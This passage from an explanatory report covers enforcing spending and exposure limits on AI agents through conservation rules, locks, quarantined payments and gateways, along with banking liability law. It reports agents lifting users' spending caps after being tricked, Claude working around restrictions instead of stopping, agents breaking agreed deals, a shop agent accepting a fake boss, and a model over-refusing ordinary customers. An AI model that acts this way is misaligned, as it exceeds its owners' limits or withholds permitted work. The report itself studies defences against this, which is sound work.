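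But the coordinating agent could issue twenty such credentials, which would turn a $5 permission into $20 of spending, and each credential would pass the check. Prakash states that the amount is a ceiling for one credential, and leaves the running total to the software that runs the agents. An agent can add its actual costs to the credential when it finishes, but by default nobody verifies that figure.

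In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which included forged credentials and delegation beyond the permitted depth. This is good evidence that a sub-agent can't raise its own limit. But none of the attacks involved spending one budget through several valid credentials, so the tests don't show whether total spending stays within the budget.

### The shares must fit within the parent's budget

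To make permissions behave like a balance, the software can apply a conservation rule. If an agent has R left and gives its sub-agents shares of r₁ to rₙ, then:

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ R

Under the conservation rule, an agent that gives part of its budget to a sub-agent keeps only the remainder. If every agent follows this rule, the whole tree can never hold more than the first agent started with. In an earlier example, an agent with a $1,000 daily cap and its three levels of sub-agents had combined caps of $11,872. Under the conservation rule, they would share the original $1,000.

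*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) applies this rule to money, tokens and other resources. It cites a case from 2025 in which two agents in a team of four kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. If they spent at an even pace, a $10,000 limit on the team's total spending would have stopped them on the third day.

A parent agent can divide its budget equally, in proportion to the expected work, or according to what its sub-agents request. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs. With a 10% reserve, the shop can split its $10,000 budget among three sub-agents at $3,000 each. If one finishes after spending $1,800, its remaining $1,200 goes into the reserve, raising it to $2,200, and the other two can ask for part of that.

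Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research tasks, each with a team of three agents. The shares never added up to more than the team's budget. In one task, though, an agent with a share of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The conservation rule limits what the parent hands out, but this software counted a call's tokens only after the call had finished. To limit spending as well, the software would have to reserve the worst-case amount before each action, as an exposure budget does.

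Wang (2026) describes the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol (AESP), which combines shares with reservations. The owner has to approve each new sub-agent, and the software then reserves the sub-agent's limits out of its parent's remaining budget. The software also debits the parent for every payment the sub-agent makes, so the first agent's record covers the whole tree.

Suppose the shop's main agent may spend $1,000 a day, and $300 of that is set aside for a sub-agent, so the main agent can spend $700 itself. If the sub-agent then pays a supplier $200, the payment appears in both agents' records. It should count against the $300 already set aside, because otherwise the main agent's record would count the same money twice.

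AESP keeps a separate budget for each currency on each blockchain and doesn't convert between them. If the owner allows $1,000 of the same stablecoin on each of two blockchains, the agent can spend $2,000 in total. An owner who wants one total would need another limit that covers both.

### Two agents checking at once

Sub-agents can also share one pool without dividing it, but then two of them may try to spend the same money. Suppose $200 is left and two sub-agents each want to place a $200 order. If both check the balance before either pays, both will see enough money and place their orders. Programmers call this a race condition. The usual remedy is a lock, which makes the second sub-agent wait until the first has checked the balance and set its money aside.

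Khan's catalog of overruns includes such cases. To reproduce the problem, Khan had three sub-agents each make one call to Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost 23 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. The designs with reservations set aside 31 units per call.

| Design | Budget | Runs over budget | Calls allowed | Units spent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 30 of 30 | 3 | 69 |
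| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 0 of 30 | 1 | 23 |
| Separate shares that can't be copied | 60 | 0 of 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate shares that can't be copied | 100 | 0 of 30 | 3 | 69 |

Khan wrote the separate shares in Rust, a programming language that tracks which part of a program owns each value. When a program hands a budget to a sub-agent, it loses its own access to that budget. Code that tries to use the budget again or copy it won't compile, meaning it can't be turned into a working program. All three versions of the faulty shared budget that Khan tried to write this way failed to compile. In a separate live test, four sub-agents working at once spent 4 cents of a 5-cent budget.

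Khan acknowledges that the locked counter prevented overspending just as well. The Rust version's advantage is that a programmer can't forget the lock. That's valuable in a large project, but it helps few existing agents, because most of the projects in the catalog use Python and none uses Rust.

As in Khan's retry-loop test, the runs were nearly identical, so the table shows how the fault works but doesn't measure how often it happens. The counter without a lock was also safe whenever the budget covered all three calls, so a developer who tested it with a budget that large would never notice the fault.

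### A budget for two pays for three

Khan's protection works inside one running program. The shop's sub-agents may run on several computers and pay through a company that uses yet another, and messages between them can get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe how a budget for two payments can then pay for three. Suppose the owner has allowed two payments of $200, one for sub-agent A and one for sub-agent B:

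1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but no reply arrives.
3. The software stops waiting, assumes that A has failed, and puts A's $200 back into the budget.
4. B receives the $200 and makes another payment.
5. A's original request, which was only delayed, goes through.

The shop has now paid $600 from a $400 budget. The shares never added up to more than $400, and B had money in its share each time it paid. The mistake was to treat the missing reply as proof that A had paid nothing.

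Waiting longer wouldn't solve this, because even after a day without a reply, the software can't tell whether the request was lost, is still on its way, or has already led to a payment.

Many payment services use an idempotency key, a number that identifies a request, to recognize a repeated request and charge for it only once. This would prevent a double charge if A resent its request, but not here, because A's payment and B's second payment are different requests with different keys.

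Keeping a copy of the ledger on each computer doesn't help either. If both copies show $200 and each sub-agent spends it, both copies will later show zero, even though $400 has gone out. The owner can ask for a refund, but the seller may refuse, and the shop has overspent in the meantime.

### Holding the money until the outcome is known

Zhu and Wang's remedy is never to free up money just because time has passed. Every payment goes through a gateway, a program that checks payment requests and records their results. The process for A's payment would be:

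1. The software deducts $200 from the main agent's budget and transfers it to A. Until A's record has accepted the transfer, nobody can spend the money.
2. When A wants to pay, the software reserves the most that the payment could cost. It ties the reservation to this recipient, this purchase and a unique number.
3. Before it sends anything, the software moves the reservation into quarantine, which holds money for payments whose outcome is unknown. At the same moment, it signs a permit for the payment.
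4. The software sends the request and the permit to the gateway. The gateway checks both and accepts the request once. If the same request arrives again, the gateway returns the earlier result.
5. If the payment succeeds, the gateway issues a signed receipt. The software records the actual cost as spent and gives A back the rest.
6. If no reply arrives, the software asks the gateway what happened. It releases the full amount only if the gateway confirms that it never accepted the request and has blocked it from now on.
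7. If the gateway can't settle the matter, the money stays in quarantine. The owner can write it off, but the agents can never use it again.

With this process, A's $200 would have stayed in quarantine and B's second payment would have failed. When A's delayed payment went through, the total would have been $400.

The gateway has to block the request in step 6 because a request that hasn't arrived yet could arrive a second later. If the gateway accepted the request before the block, the payment may still complete, so its money has to stay in quarantine until there is a receipt.

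The software moves the money into quarantine (step 3) before sending the request (step 4) because, if it sent the request first and the computer then crashed, the shop could make a payment that no record covered. The drawback is that a crash between the two steps leaves $200 stuck until the gateway confirms that it received nothing.

### Two equations

Zhu and Wang keep track of six places where budget money can be. The amounts in this example are for the shop:

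| Place | Symbol | Amount |
|---|:---:|---:|
| Available to an agent | A | $6,000 |
| On its way from one agent to another | T | $1,000 |
| Reserved for a request not yet sent | R | $400 |
| In quarantine | Q | $200 |
| Spent | C | $2,300 |
| Written off because the outcome stayed unknown | F | $100 |

The first conservation equation requires these amounts to add up to the original budget, B:

A + T + R + Q + C + F = B

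Here the total is $10,000. A retry, crash or transfer may move money from one place to another, but it must not create any.

The second conservation rule connects the ledger to the payments themselves. Every payment p that the gateway makes must have exactly one record o that covers it, and no record may cover two payments:

for every p there is exactly one o such that o covers p

Let c be the actual cost of each settled payment, and u the maximum cost of each payment in quarantine or written off. Then:

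sum of all c + sum of all u ≤ B

In the example, the sums are $2,300 and $300, so the requests sent so far can cost the shop at most $2,600.

The ledger can balance even when the second rule is broken. Suppose the gateway charges $200 for a payment but reports a cost of zero. The software returns the $200 to the available money, and the six amounts still add up to $10,000. The shop has lost $200, and the ledger doesn't show the loss.

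Combining budgets can also overstate how much money is left. If two sub-agents each report $300 left and pass their work to a third, the third can't simply add the figures, because both may refer to the same $300. The software has to check that the two balances don't overlap, and remove the money from both when it creates the new balance.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang prove that the design keeps to both rules if their assumptions hold. They also used software to check all 16,592 situations that could arise in a small model with two agents and two units of budget, and none broke the rules. When they changed the design to refund money after a timeout, the same search quickly found the lost-reply failure. In a separate model of combining budgets, a faulty version that accepted outdated records turned four units of budget into eight.

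They then built a working version with two programs and separate databases. Over ten test cases, they forcibly stopped one of the programs nine times, for instance just before or after it saved a reservation. An independent checking program found no violations.

This is good evidence that the order of the steps protects the budget when a program crashes. The working version didn't transfer money between separate databases or combine budgets, so only the proofs and the small models support those parts. The tests also used no AI models and no real payment company, so they don't show how often a real shop would lose a reply or how long its money would stay in quarantine.

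### Agents that lose contact

A shared ledger works only while the agents can reach it. Suppose $200 remains, not assigned to any sub-agent, and sub-agents A and B lose contact with the ledger and each other. The owner wants either of them to be able to spend the money without waiting.

If only one of A and B needs to place an order, that agent has to approve the payment by itself. Now suppose both need to place an order. A doesn't know about B's order, so its situation looks the same as if it were the only one ordering, and it approves. B does the same, and together they spend $400.

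Zhu and Wang use this argument to prove that no system can let isolated agents spend the same unassigned money and also guarantee that they spend it only once. Letting each agent decide at random doesn't help, because both will sometimes approve spending it. So the owner has to assign the $200 to one of them beforehand, or accept that neither can spend it until they are back in contact.

Dividing money in advance leaves some of it idle. The next table shows what happens if the shop splits $1,000 equally and every order costs $200.

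| Sub-agents | Share of each | Orders if all are busy | Money left idle | Orders if only one is busy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $1,000 | 5 | $0 | 5 |
| 2 | $500 | 4 | $200 | 2 |
| 3 | $333 | 3 | $400 | 1 |
| 4 | $250 | 4 | $200 | 1 |
| 5 | $200 | 5 | $0 | 1 |
| 10 | $100 | 0 | $1,000 | 0 |

With ten sub-agents, none of them can order anything, although the shop has enough money for five orders. The same thing happened in Khan's test, where three equal shares of a 60-unit budget were 20 units each, too small for a 31-unit reservation. The shared counter with a lock allowed one call.

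The owner can reduce the waste by giving larger shares to the sub-agents that are likely to need them and by moving unused money whenever they are in contact. A poor forecast leaves more money idle but can't cause overspending, because each sub-agent still has only its own share.

For the shop, one shared ledger is probably better than fixed shares. A sub-agent that can't reach the ledger can wait, and sending an order of mugs an hour late does little harm. Fixed shares make more sense where agents are often out of contact or a delay does a lot of harm.

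Quarantine can also leave money idle. A faulty or manipulated sub-agent could tie up all the money available to it by starting payments that never get a clear result. If it draws on the shared $10,000, it could stop all the other sub-agents from buying anything. A maximum for each sub-agent, in addition to the shared budget, would limit how much any one of them could tie up.

### Every payment has to go through the gateway

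All of these guarantees fail if an agent can pay without going through the shared budget. If one of the shop's sub-agents finds a saved card number or can log in to a supplier's account, it can place an order that is never counted. Zhu and Wang therefore assume that agents have no such access.

Wang makes the same assumption about AESP, because an agent that could sign transactions directly could ignore every limit. The recommended setup keeps the signing key, the rules and the running totals in a separate process whose records the agent can't change. That process reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself rather than the agent's description. It also checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step. Once a signed transaction has left the process, AESP keeps the money reserved, since the agent could still send the transaction later.

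Zhu and Wang's guarantees also depend on several other conditions:

- The gateway must prevent any charge above the reserved maximum, including taxes or tips that a seller adds later.
- The gateway must recognize repeated requests and report their results correctly. If a seller provides receipts but can't confirm that a payment didn't happen, some money may stay in quarantine forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the budget can't guarantee a limit on the real cost.
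- The software must identify correctly what each request will buy and which budget has to pay for it.
- The records must survive crashes, and nobody may be able to forge or alter them.
- The owner must not issue overlapping budgets. If the owner approves $5,000 for advertising and another $5,000 for all purchases, including advertising, the agents can spend $10,000 without exceeding either budget.

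These conditions are demanding but realistic for payments. A company that holds the wallet's keys, as Fireblocks does, can refuse to sign anything outside the budget. A small shop could also do without an automatic refund process if few of its payments have an unknown outcome, because the owner can leave each $200 in quarantine until the bank statement arrives.

Contracts are harder to control. If the shop's agent accepts a one-year plan with a free first month by ticking a box on a website, no payment goes through the gateway at that point. To catch such contracts, the gateway would have to control the shop's money, supplier accounts and signing key. The sub-agents could then compare offers and fill in orders, but only the gateway could accept the terms, and it would first reserve the contract's full cost.

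## Do AI models keep to the limits they are given?

A gateway that controls the shop's money, keys and supplier accounts takes work to set up. The owner could instead add one sentence to the agent's instructions, such as "never commit the shop to more than $10,000". That would take almost no work and would cover contracts as well as payments. But the model would have to remember the limit for months, and keep to it even when breaking it would help with the task.

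### Fifteen businesses with $1,000 each

A test with real money ended in December 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Andon Labs is a company that tests agents by letting them run shops. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the setup. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account and a debit card, and its agent could create sub-agents. All fifteen lost money:

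| Model | Sales | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

No business lost much more than half of its $1,000 starting balance, so none reached the limit that balance set. Fable lost money mainly on heavy advertising, a running expense rather than a single growing bet. The loss figures exclude the cost of running the models, and 77 hours is too short to show what happens when monthly bills come due.

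The models interpreted the same rules very differently. Astra applied a 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away customers it could have served. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, which kept its commitments low but didn't help it make sales. Neon promised customers things it didn't have yet, which a bank balance doesn't show. An owner who switches models may therefore have a different exposure under the same instructions.

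### When the agent loses track

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In a long job, older text drops out unless other software saves it and shows it to the model again.

Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about a month after opening, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of it and made $5,700 in sales. Some of the spending was for setting up the café, but Mona had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of the context window. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was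 still unprofitable in November. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as customers spent.

Mona's unnecessary orders are an example of repetition. Mona would have found it hard to follow an instruction to spend at most $500 on supplies without a record of what it had already bought. The agent that gave away $441,000 worth of its tokens had also lost track of its own wallet.

An agent can also lose track of a rule. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a store in San Francisco. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written.

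*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar lapses in a simulation. Five models each did three 180-day runs, managing 20 vending machines and starting with 40,000 yuan each time. All 15 runs ended with more money than they started with, but only GPT-6.1 Sol did better than a simple program with fixed restocking rules. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. It bought another 80 units of one product that wasn't selling, even though the warehouse already held 2,158. The agents had to pay for stock when they ordered it, so the simulation doesn't show whether they would have run up debts with suppliers.

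In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put more units of a product into its machines than the warehouse had. The simulator blocked the attempt and the agent corrected the mistake, but five days later the agent tried the same thing and the simulator blocked it again. The agent hadn't retained the correction, but this did no harm because the check didn't depend on the agent's memory.

### Showing an agent its budget

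Software could remind the agent of its remaining budget at every step. Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* tested this with agents that fix software bugs. Ramp sells tools for controlling company spending, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Each agent had 50,000 tokens per task and saw a running count of how many it had left. In more than 14,000 messages, no agent mentioned the budget, and the counter didn't noticeably change how much they used. Lowering an agent's score for using more tokens made no difference either.

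Ramp Labs then made the agent decide, when its tokens ran out, whether to stop or give itself more. When more tokens were the default, the agent approved them 97% of the time. When the prompt presented the two choices neutrally, it still approved them 79% of the time.

A separate model might be stricter because it hasn't done the work it is judging. Ramp Labs had six models decide whether to grant more tokens to 100 unfinished tasks, half of which would succeed with them. The models were right in 49% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When they also received wrong advice from a supposed colleague, they were right in 6% to 52% of cases. When they were told the actual chance of success, all six were right every time. A second model can therefore apply a rule to reliable figures, but without them it is a poor judge of whether an agent should get more money.

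Models fail to keep to limits on money as well as on tokens. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models lifted spending caps their users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### A manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic has let versions of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office since 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions for the first month, which warned the agent that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop still lost money, partly because employees talked the agent into selling metal cubes at a loss.

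Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and an AI "CEO" that had to approve all financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A refund costs the shop more than a discount, so limiting discounts alone doesn't protect its money. Anthropic notes that the CEO and the agent running the shop used the same model and shared many weaknesses.

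Both agents also welcomed a contract for 400 pounds of onions. An employee would buy the onions in January, and the shop would pay the difference if they cost more than $0.65 a pound. The shop would owe $540 if the price rose to $2 a pound, and there was no upper limit on what it could owe. The deal ended because another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic had kept the agent from making payments by itself so that a person would check every purchase. That check was sensible, but this contract required no payment until January, so the check would not have applied until then.

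Most of the shop's losses came from repeated small favors. The onion contract could have cost more than any of those favors, and an exposure budget would have blocked it because the potential loss was unlimited.

The agents were also easy to mislead about who was in charge. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the CEO. The agent accepted this and eventually announced that a human colleague had been elected as the actual CEO. Wall Street Journal journalists later tested the agent in their newsroom. In their account, which To Vima republished, it gave away almost all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that someone had persuaded it to buy.

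Agents have become better at running shops since then. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the office shop was now doing about as well as people could. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of one vending machine, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of $15,515 over a year. This is good evidence that models can manage money over a long period, but weaker evidence that they keep to limits, because the score counts only the final balance.

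### Fixed and freely chosen bets

Bets can grow after a loss, while purchases for a shop usually don't. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 per game to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a dollar bet returned 90 cents on average and the best choice was not to play. The models could stop at any time.

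In half of the games, every bet was $10. Depending on the model, between 0% and 3.1% of these games ended in bankruptcy. In the other half, the model chose a bet of $5 to $100 in each round, and between 5% and 72% of games ended in bankruptcy.

Growing stakes were part of the reason. After a loss, models that chose their own bets increased the share of their balance at risk by an average of 58%. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10%, only because $10 is a larger share of a smaller balance.

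How long the models kept betting also mattered. The researchers tested three of the models in two versions of the game with the same maximum bet. One version required the maximum every time, and the other allowed smaller bets. The models went bankrupt more often when they could bet less, by 7 to 45 percentage points. With a maximum of $70, GPT-4o-mini bet about $15 to $20 at a time but kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

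A cap on each bet therefore doesn't protect the $100. A player who never stops will bet an average of $100 ÷ 0.10 = $1,000 before losing everything, just as the shop could spend ten times its starting balance when each dollar brought back 90 cents. A $50 limit on the total of all bets would cap the loss at $50, however the model played.

Models were also bad at limiting themselves. In a second game, prompting models to set a profit goal nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. In almost half of the games with such a prompt, the model raised its goal during play.

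The six models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2024 and 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The study is more useful for showing that the danger comes from letting a model choose again after each loss, and a trading agent has that choice all day.

### Limits that several agents share

If the shop's ten sub-agents share a budget that exists only in their instructions, the owner is relying on all ten to obey it. If they run on the same model, a trick that gets one to overspend may work on the others too, so they aren't ten independent safeguards. For example, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and the AI agent acting as its CEO both welcomed the onion contract.

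Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that when Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. If sub-agents share a budget, a single one that works around a restriction can spend money that the others' plans depend on.

Agents can break agreements they make with each other, so limits still need to be enforced. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Sub-agents working for the same shop have less reason to compete, unless the owner judges each one by its own sales.

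### Did the tests set the models up to fail?

Many of these experiments put the limit in conflict with the task. In Ramp Labs' test, stopping counted as failure. The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told that only its final bank balance counts. Anthropic's employees and the journalists were trying to trick the shop's agent. So the results don't show how often an agent would break a limit in ordinary use.

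But a shop owner creates the same conflict by asking an agent to increase sales and stay within a budget. A limit makes a difference only when the agent would otherwise spend more, so a test without this conflict would provide little evidence of whether the limit works.

A second objection is that the best models now make very few mistakes, but the tests are too small to rule out regular breaches. In the payment tests by Chen and colleagues, three models made no budget errors in 80 tasks each. A model that broke a limit once in 50 tasks on average would still have about a one in five chance of completing 80 without a breach. If it placed ten orders a day, it would break a limit about every five days.

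Knowing the budget also appears to help. Ye and Tan cite TALE, a method that gives the model a token budget. It reduced token use by 68% with less than a 5% loss of accuracy. They also cite a 2025 study in which letting agents use their tools more often improved their results only when the agents also kept track of their budget. Lee and colleagues found that telling models to maximize their expected winnings reduced the extra bankruptcies that occurred when models chose their own bets.

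This is a strong reason to tell the agent its limit, since an agent that knows it has $400 left can look for cheaper packaging instead of placing orders that the gateway will refuse. But it gives little support for relying on the instruction alone, because models using TALE often went over the budget when it was tight, which is when the owner most needs it to hold.

### What to enforce outside the model

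The owner can decide where each limit belongs by considering how much harm a single breach could do. If the agent ignores a preference for brown packaging, the shop gets white boxes, but if it ignores a limit on contracts, the shop could owe $120,000. The packaging preference can stay in the instructions, along with matters of judgment such as which supplier seems reliable or when to negotiate.

Software outside the model should enforce the limits on total payments, total exposure and the number of sub-agents. It should also block payments to anyone not on the permitted list, and any loans, guarantees or contracts that the owner hasn't allowed. The same software should keep the running totals, because an agent that has lost track of its orders can't calculate how much of each limit remains.

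Only the owner, or someone the owner has chosen, should be able to raise these limits. The request should reach that person through an account or device that the agent can't use, and the software should verify who is answering. The agent shouldn't decide whose approval counts, since Anthropic's shopkeeper agent accepted a new boss because of a made-up vote.

A second model can collect the figures for the owner, but it shouldn't approve the increase. Any agent may lower a limit or freeze spending, because a mistaken freeze usually only delays the shop. Only the owner should be able to lift a freeze, since otherwise one agent could undo another's.

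## Who pays when an agent goes past its limit?

Suppose the shop has a $10,000 exposure budget and still owes $8,800 on four contracts. The gateway refuses a fifth, but the agent finds a saved login for a software seller's website and accepts another one-year contract there, for $2,400. The seller doesn't know about the budget, and the shop will probably owe the money anyway, which would bring its exposure to $11,200.

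### What the seller could reasonably believe

Actual authority is what the principal has told the agent it may do. The shop's agent had none for the fifth contract. Apparent authority is what the other side can reasonably believe the agent may do, based on what the principal has said or done. If a shop gives its purchasing manager a company email address and pays for the manager's orders for years, the next order binds the shop even if the owner has privately forbidden it. The owner could have told the supplier about the limit, which the supplier had no way to discover.

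The belief has to be reasonable and based on the owner's conduct. A manager doesn't gain unlimited authority by claiming to have it, and a supplier who gets a $400,000 mug order from a corner shop should check with the owner.

It's less clear that these rules apply to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. On that view, the click on the seller's website is the shop's own acceptance. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, also lets programs form contracts that no person has reviewed. Either way, the shop probably owes the money, unless the seller knew or should have known that something was wrong.

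Courts have ruled on simpler software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes. That case concerned wrong information, so *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about automated trades, is closer to an agent's purchase. One firm's trading program had sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the court upheld the trades. To decide whether the firm had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the code. That test works for a program with fixed rules, but it's hard to apply to a language model whose developer never considered the purchase in question.

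Blycha and colleagues argue that current protocols can prove that an agent had technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. This gap is serious when agents from several companies work together, but smaller for the shop, because its name is on the contract.

The shop may not have to pay the full $2,400. If the owner cancels at once and the seller saves $1,400 by not providing the service, the seller's loss is $1,000. But an owner who discovers the contract and keeps using the software will usually have accepted it.

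An employee who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the employer, but a program has no money of its own. The owner could try to recover its losses from the company that supplied the model. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) report in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a shop that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, and only if it showed the company was at fault.

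### Cards, bank transfers and stablecoins

If the owner blocks the card, the seller stops receiving $200 a month but can still claim what it is owed under the contract. If the agent has already paid, the owner's chance of getting the money back depends on the payment method. The table covers cases where the owner gave the agent access and the agent then overspent.

| Payment | United States | EU and UK |
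|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Owner bears at most $50, but only if the agent lacked even apparent authority and the owner got no benefit | Refund if the owner didn't consent to the payment, with exceptions for carelessness |
| Debit card or transfer, personal account | Owner bears everything until they tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments | Same as for credit cards |
| Transfer, business account | Business usually bears it if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | Same as for credit cards, but larger businesses can agree to weaker protection |
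| Stablecoin from the agent's own wallet | No general right to a refund | No general right to a refund |

The American rules come from three laws. The Truth in Lending Act sets the $50 limit for credit cards, including business cards. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers only consumers' accounts. Under the official commentary on its rules, a consumer who gives a card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission. An agent that spends $1,000 from its owner's personal account when it was supposed to spend $200 is in almost the same situation, so the owner will probably have to pay the full $1,000. With a credit card, the owner can at least argue that the agent had no apparent authority for the other $800.

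Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers business transfers, a bank that ignores a customer's written restriction on payments generally can't make the customer bear the loss from an unauthorized payment. The shop doesn't get this protection if its $1,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions.

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund payments that the customer didn't authorize. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused the card or login, or all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. The UK has similar rules, with a £35 limit, and extends them to the smallest businesses. But it's unsettled whether an agent that logs in with its owner's password gives the owner's consent, and a bank could call sharing the password grossly negligent.

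European law also protects a customer who approves a card payment without knowing the exact amount, as someone using an agent might. If the seller charges more than the customer could reasonably have expected, the customer can usually claim a refund from the bank within eight weeks. The refund doesn't cancel the contract, though, so the seller may still sue for the price.

Stablecoin payments are the hardest to recover. US and EU rules let holders redeem a stablecoin for money from its issuer, but once the agent has paid, the seller is the holder. The shop has to ask the seller for its money back or take the seller to court.

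### Banks change their terms and block agents

The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that several large American banks were updating their terms in late 2026 to make customers fully liable for wrong transfers by AI assistants. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announced new terms on outside AI tools from 24 November. According to Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), an agent's transactions now count as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", on both personal and business accounts.

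The clause may achieve less than it appears to, because consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A bank's terms therefore can't make a theft count as an authorized payment. The clause is more dangerous for a business like the shop, which the Act doesn't protect. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether such policies are unfair.

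A New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Providers are in the best position to fix a model that ignores limits, and making them pay would give them a reason to fix it. The case for making them pay is weaker if the owner never told the agent about the limit or gave it a vague one.

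Banks have also tried to keep agents out. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, and that Bank of America and JPMorgan restrict them too. Bank of America wants to settle who is liable for an agent's payments before it opens access. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents. Many banks can't tell whether an account's owner directed what an agent does in it. Most allow or plan to allow read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money.

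The banks also have a financial motive for restricting agents. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. If agents moved this money to better accounts, matching a 3% rate would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. The security concerns may still be valid, and regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, but this motive is a reason to doubt that banks will lift them as soon as the liability question is settled.

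Blocking agents protects the bank account but may not protect the owner, because the shop's agent can still pay by card or stablecoin. An owner who switches from bank transfers to stablecoins gives up whatever refund rights they had.

### What a signed mandate adds

A seller who receives a signed mandate can see the limit. If the mandate allows purchases up to $2,000 and the agent accepts a $2,400 contract, the seller can hardly claim to have believed the agent had permission. The mandate can also serve as evidence later, since neither side can change the signed terms.

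The signature also works against the owner. If the agent buys something useless for $1,900, the signature helps the seller prove that the owner authorized the purchase. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit and every seller delivers what the agent ordered, so it's unclear who should pay for the agent's poor judgment.

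A mandate also has to reach the company that needs it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the AI company has the instruction, and the payment company has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. AP2 could carry some of the missing evidence between these companies, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss or how long anyone must keep the records.

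A bigger weakness for the shop is that a mandate usually doesn't show how much of the total budget is left. If five sellers each saw a valid mandate for $2,400 and signed, the contracts would total $12,000. The owner could avoid this by stating in every mandate that a contract is valid only with a reservation number from the shop's gateway. A seller who accepted an order without one would then have a much weaker claim.

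Wagman suggests deciding in advance who bears such losses, as the card industry did when it introduced chips. The party that hadn't adopted chips bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. A similar rule for agents could make sellers bear the loss if they don't check mandates, and owners bear it if they don't issue them. Companies that write payment standards may struggle to agree on this, because each would prefer somebody else to pay.

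### The custodial user agent bill

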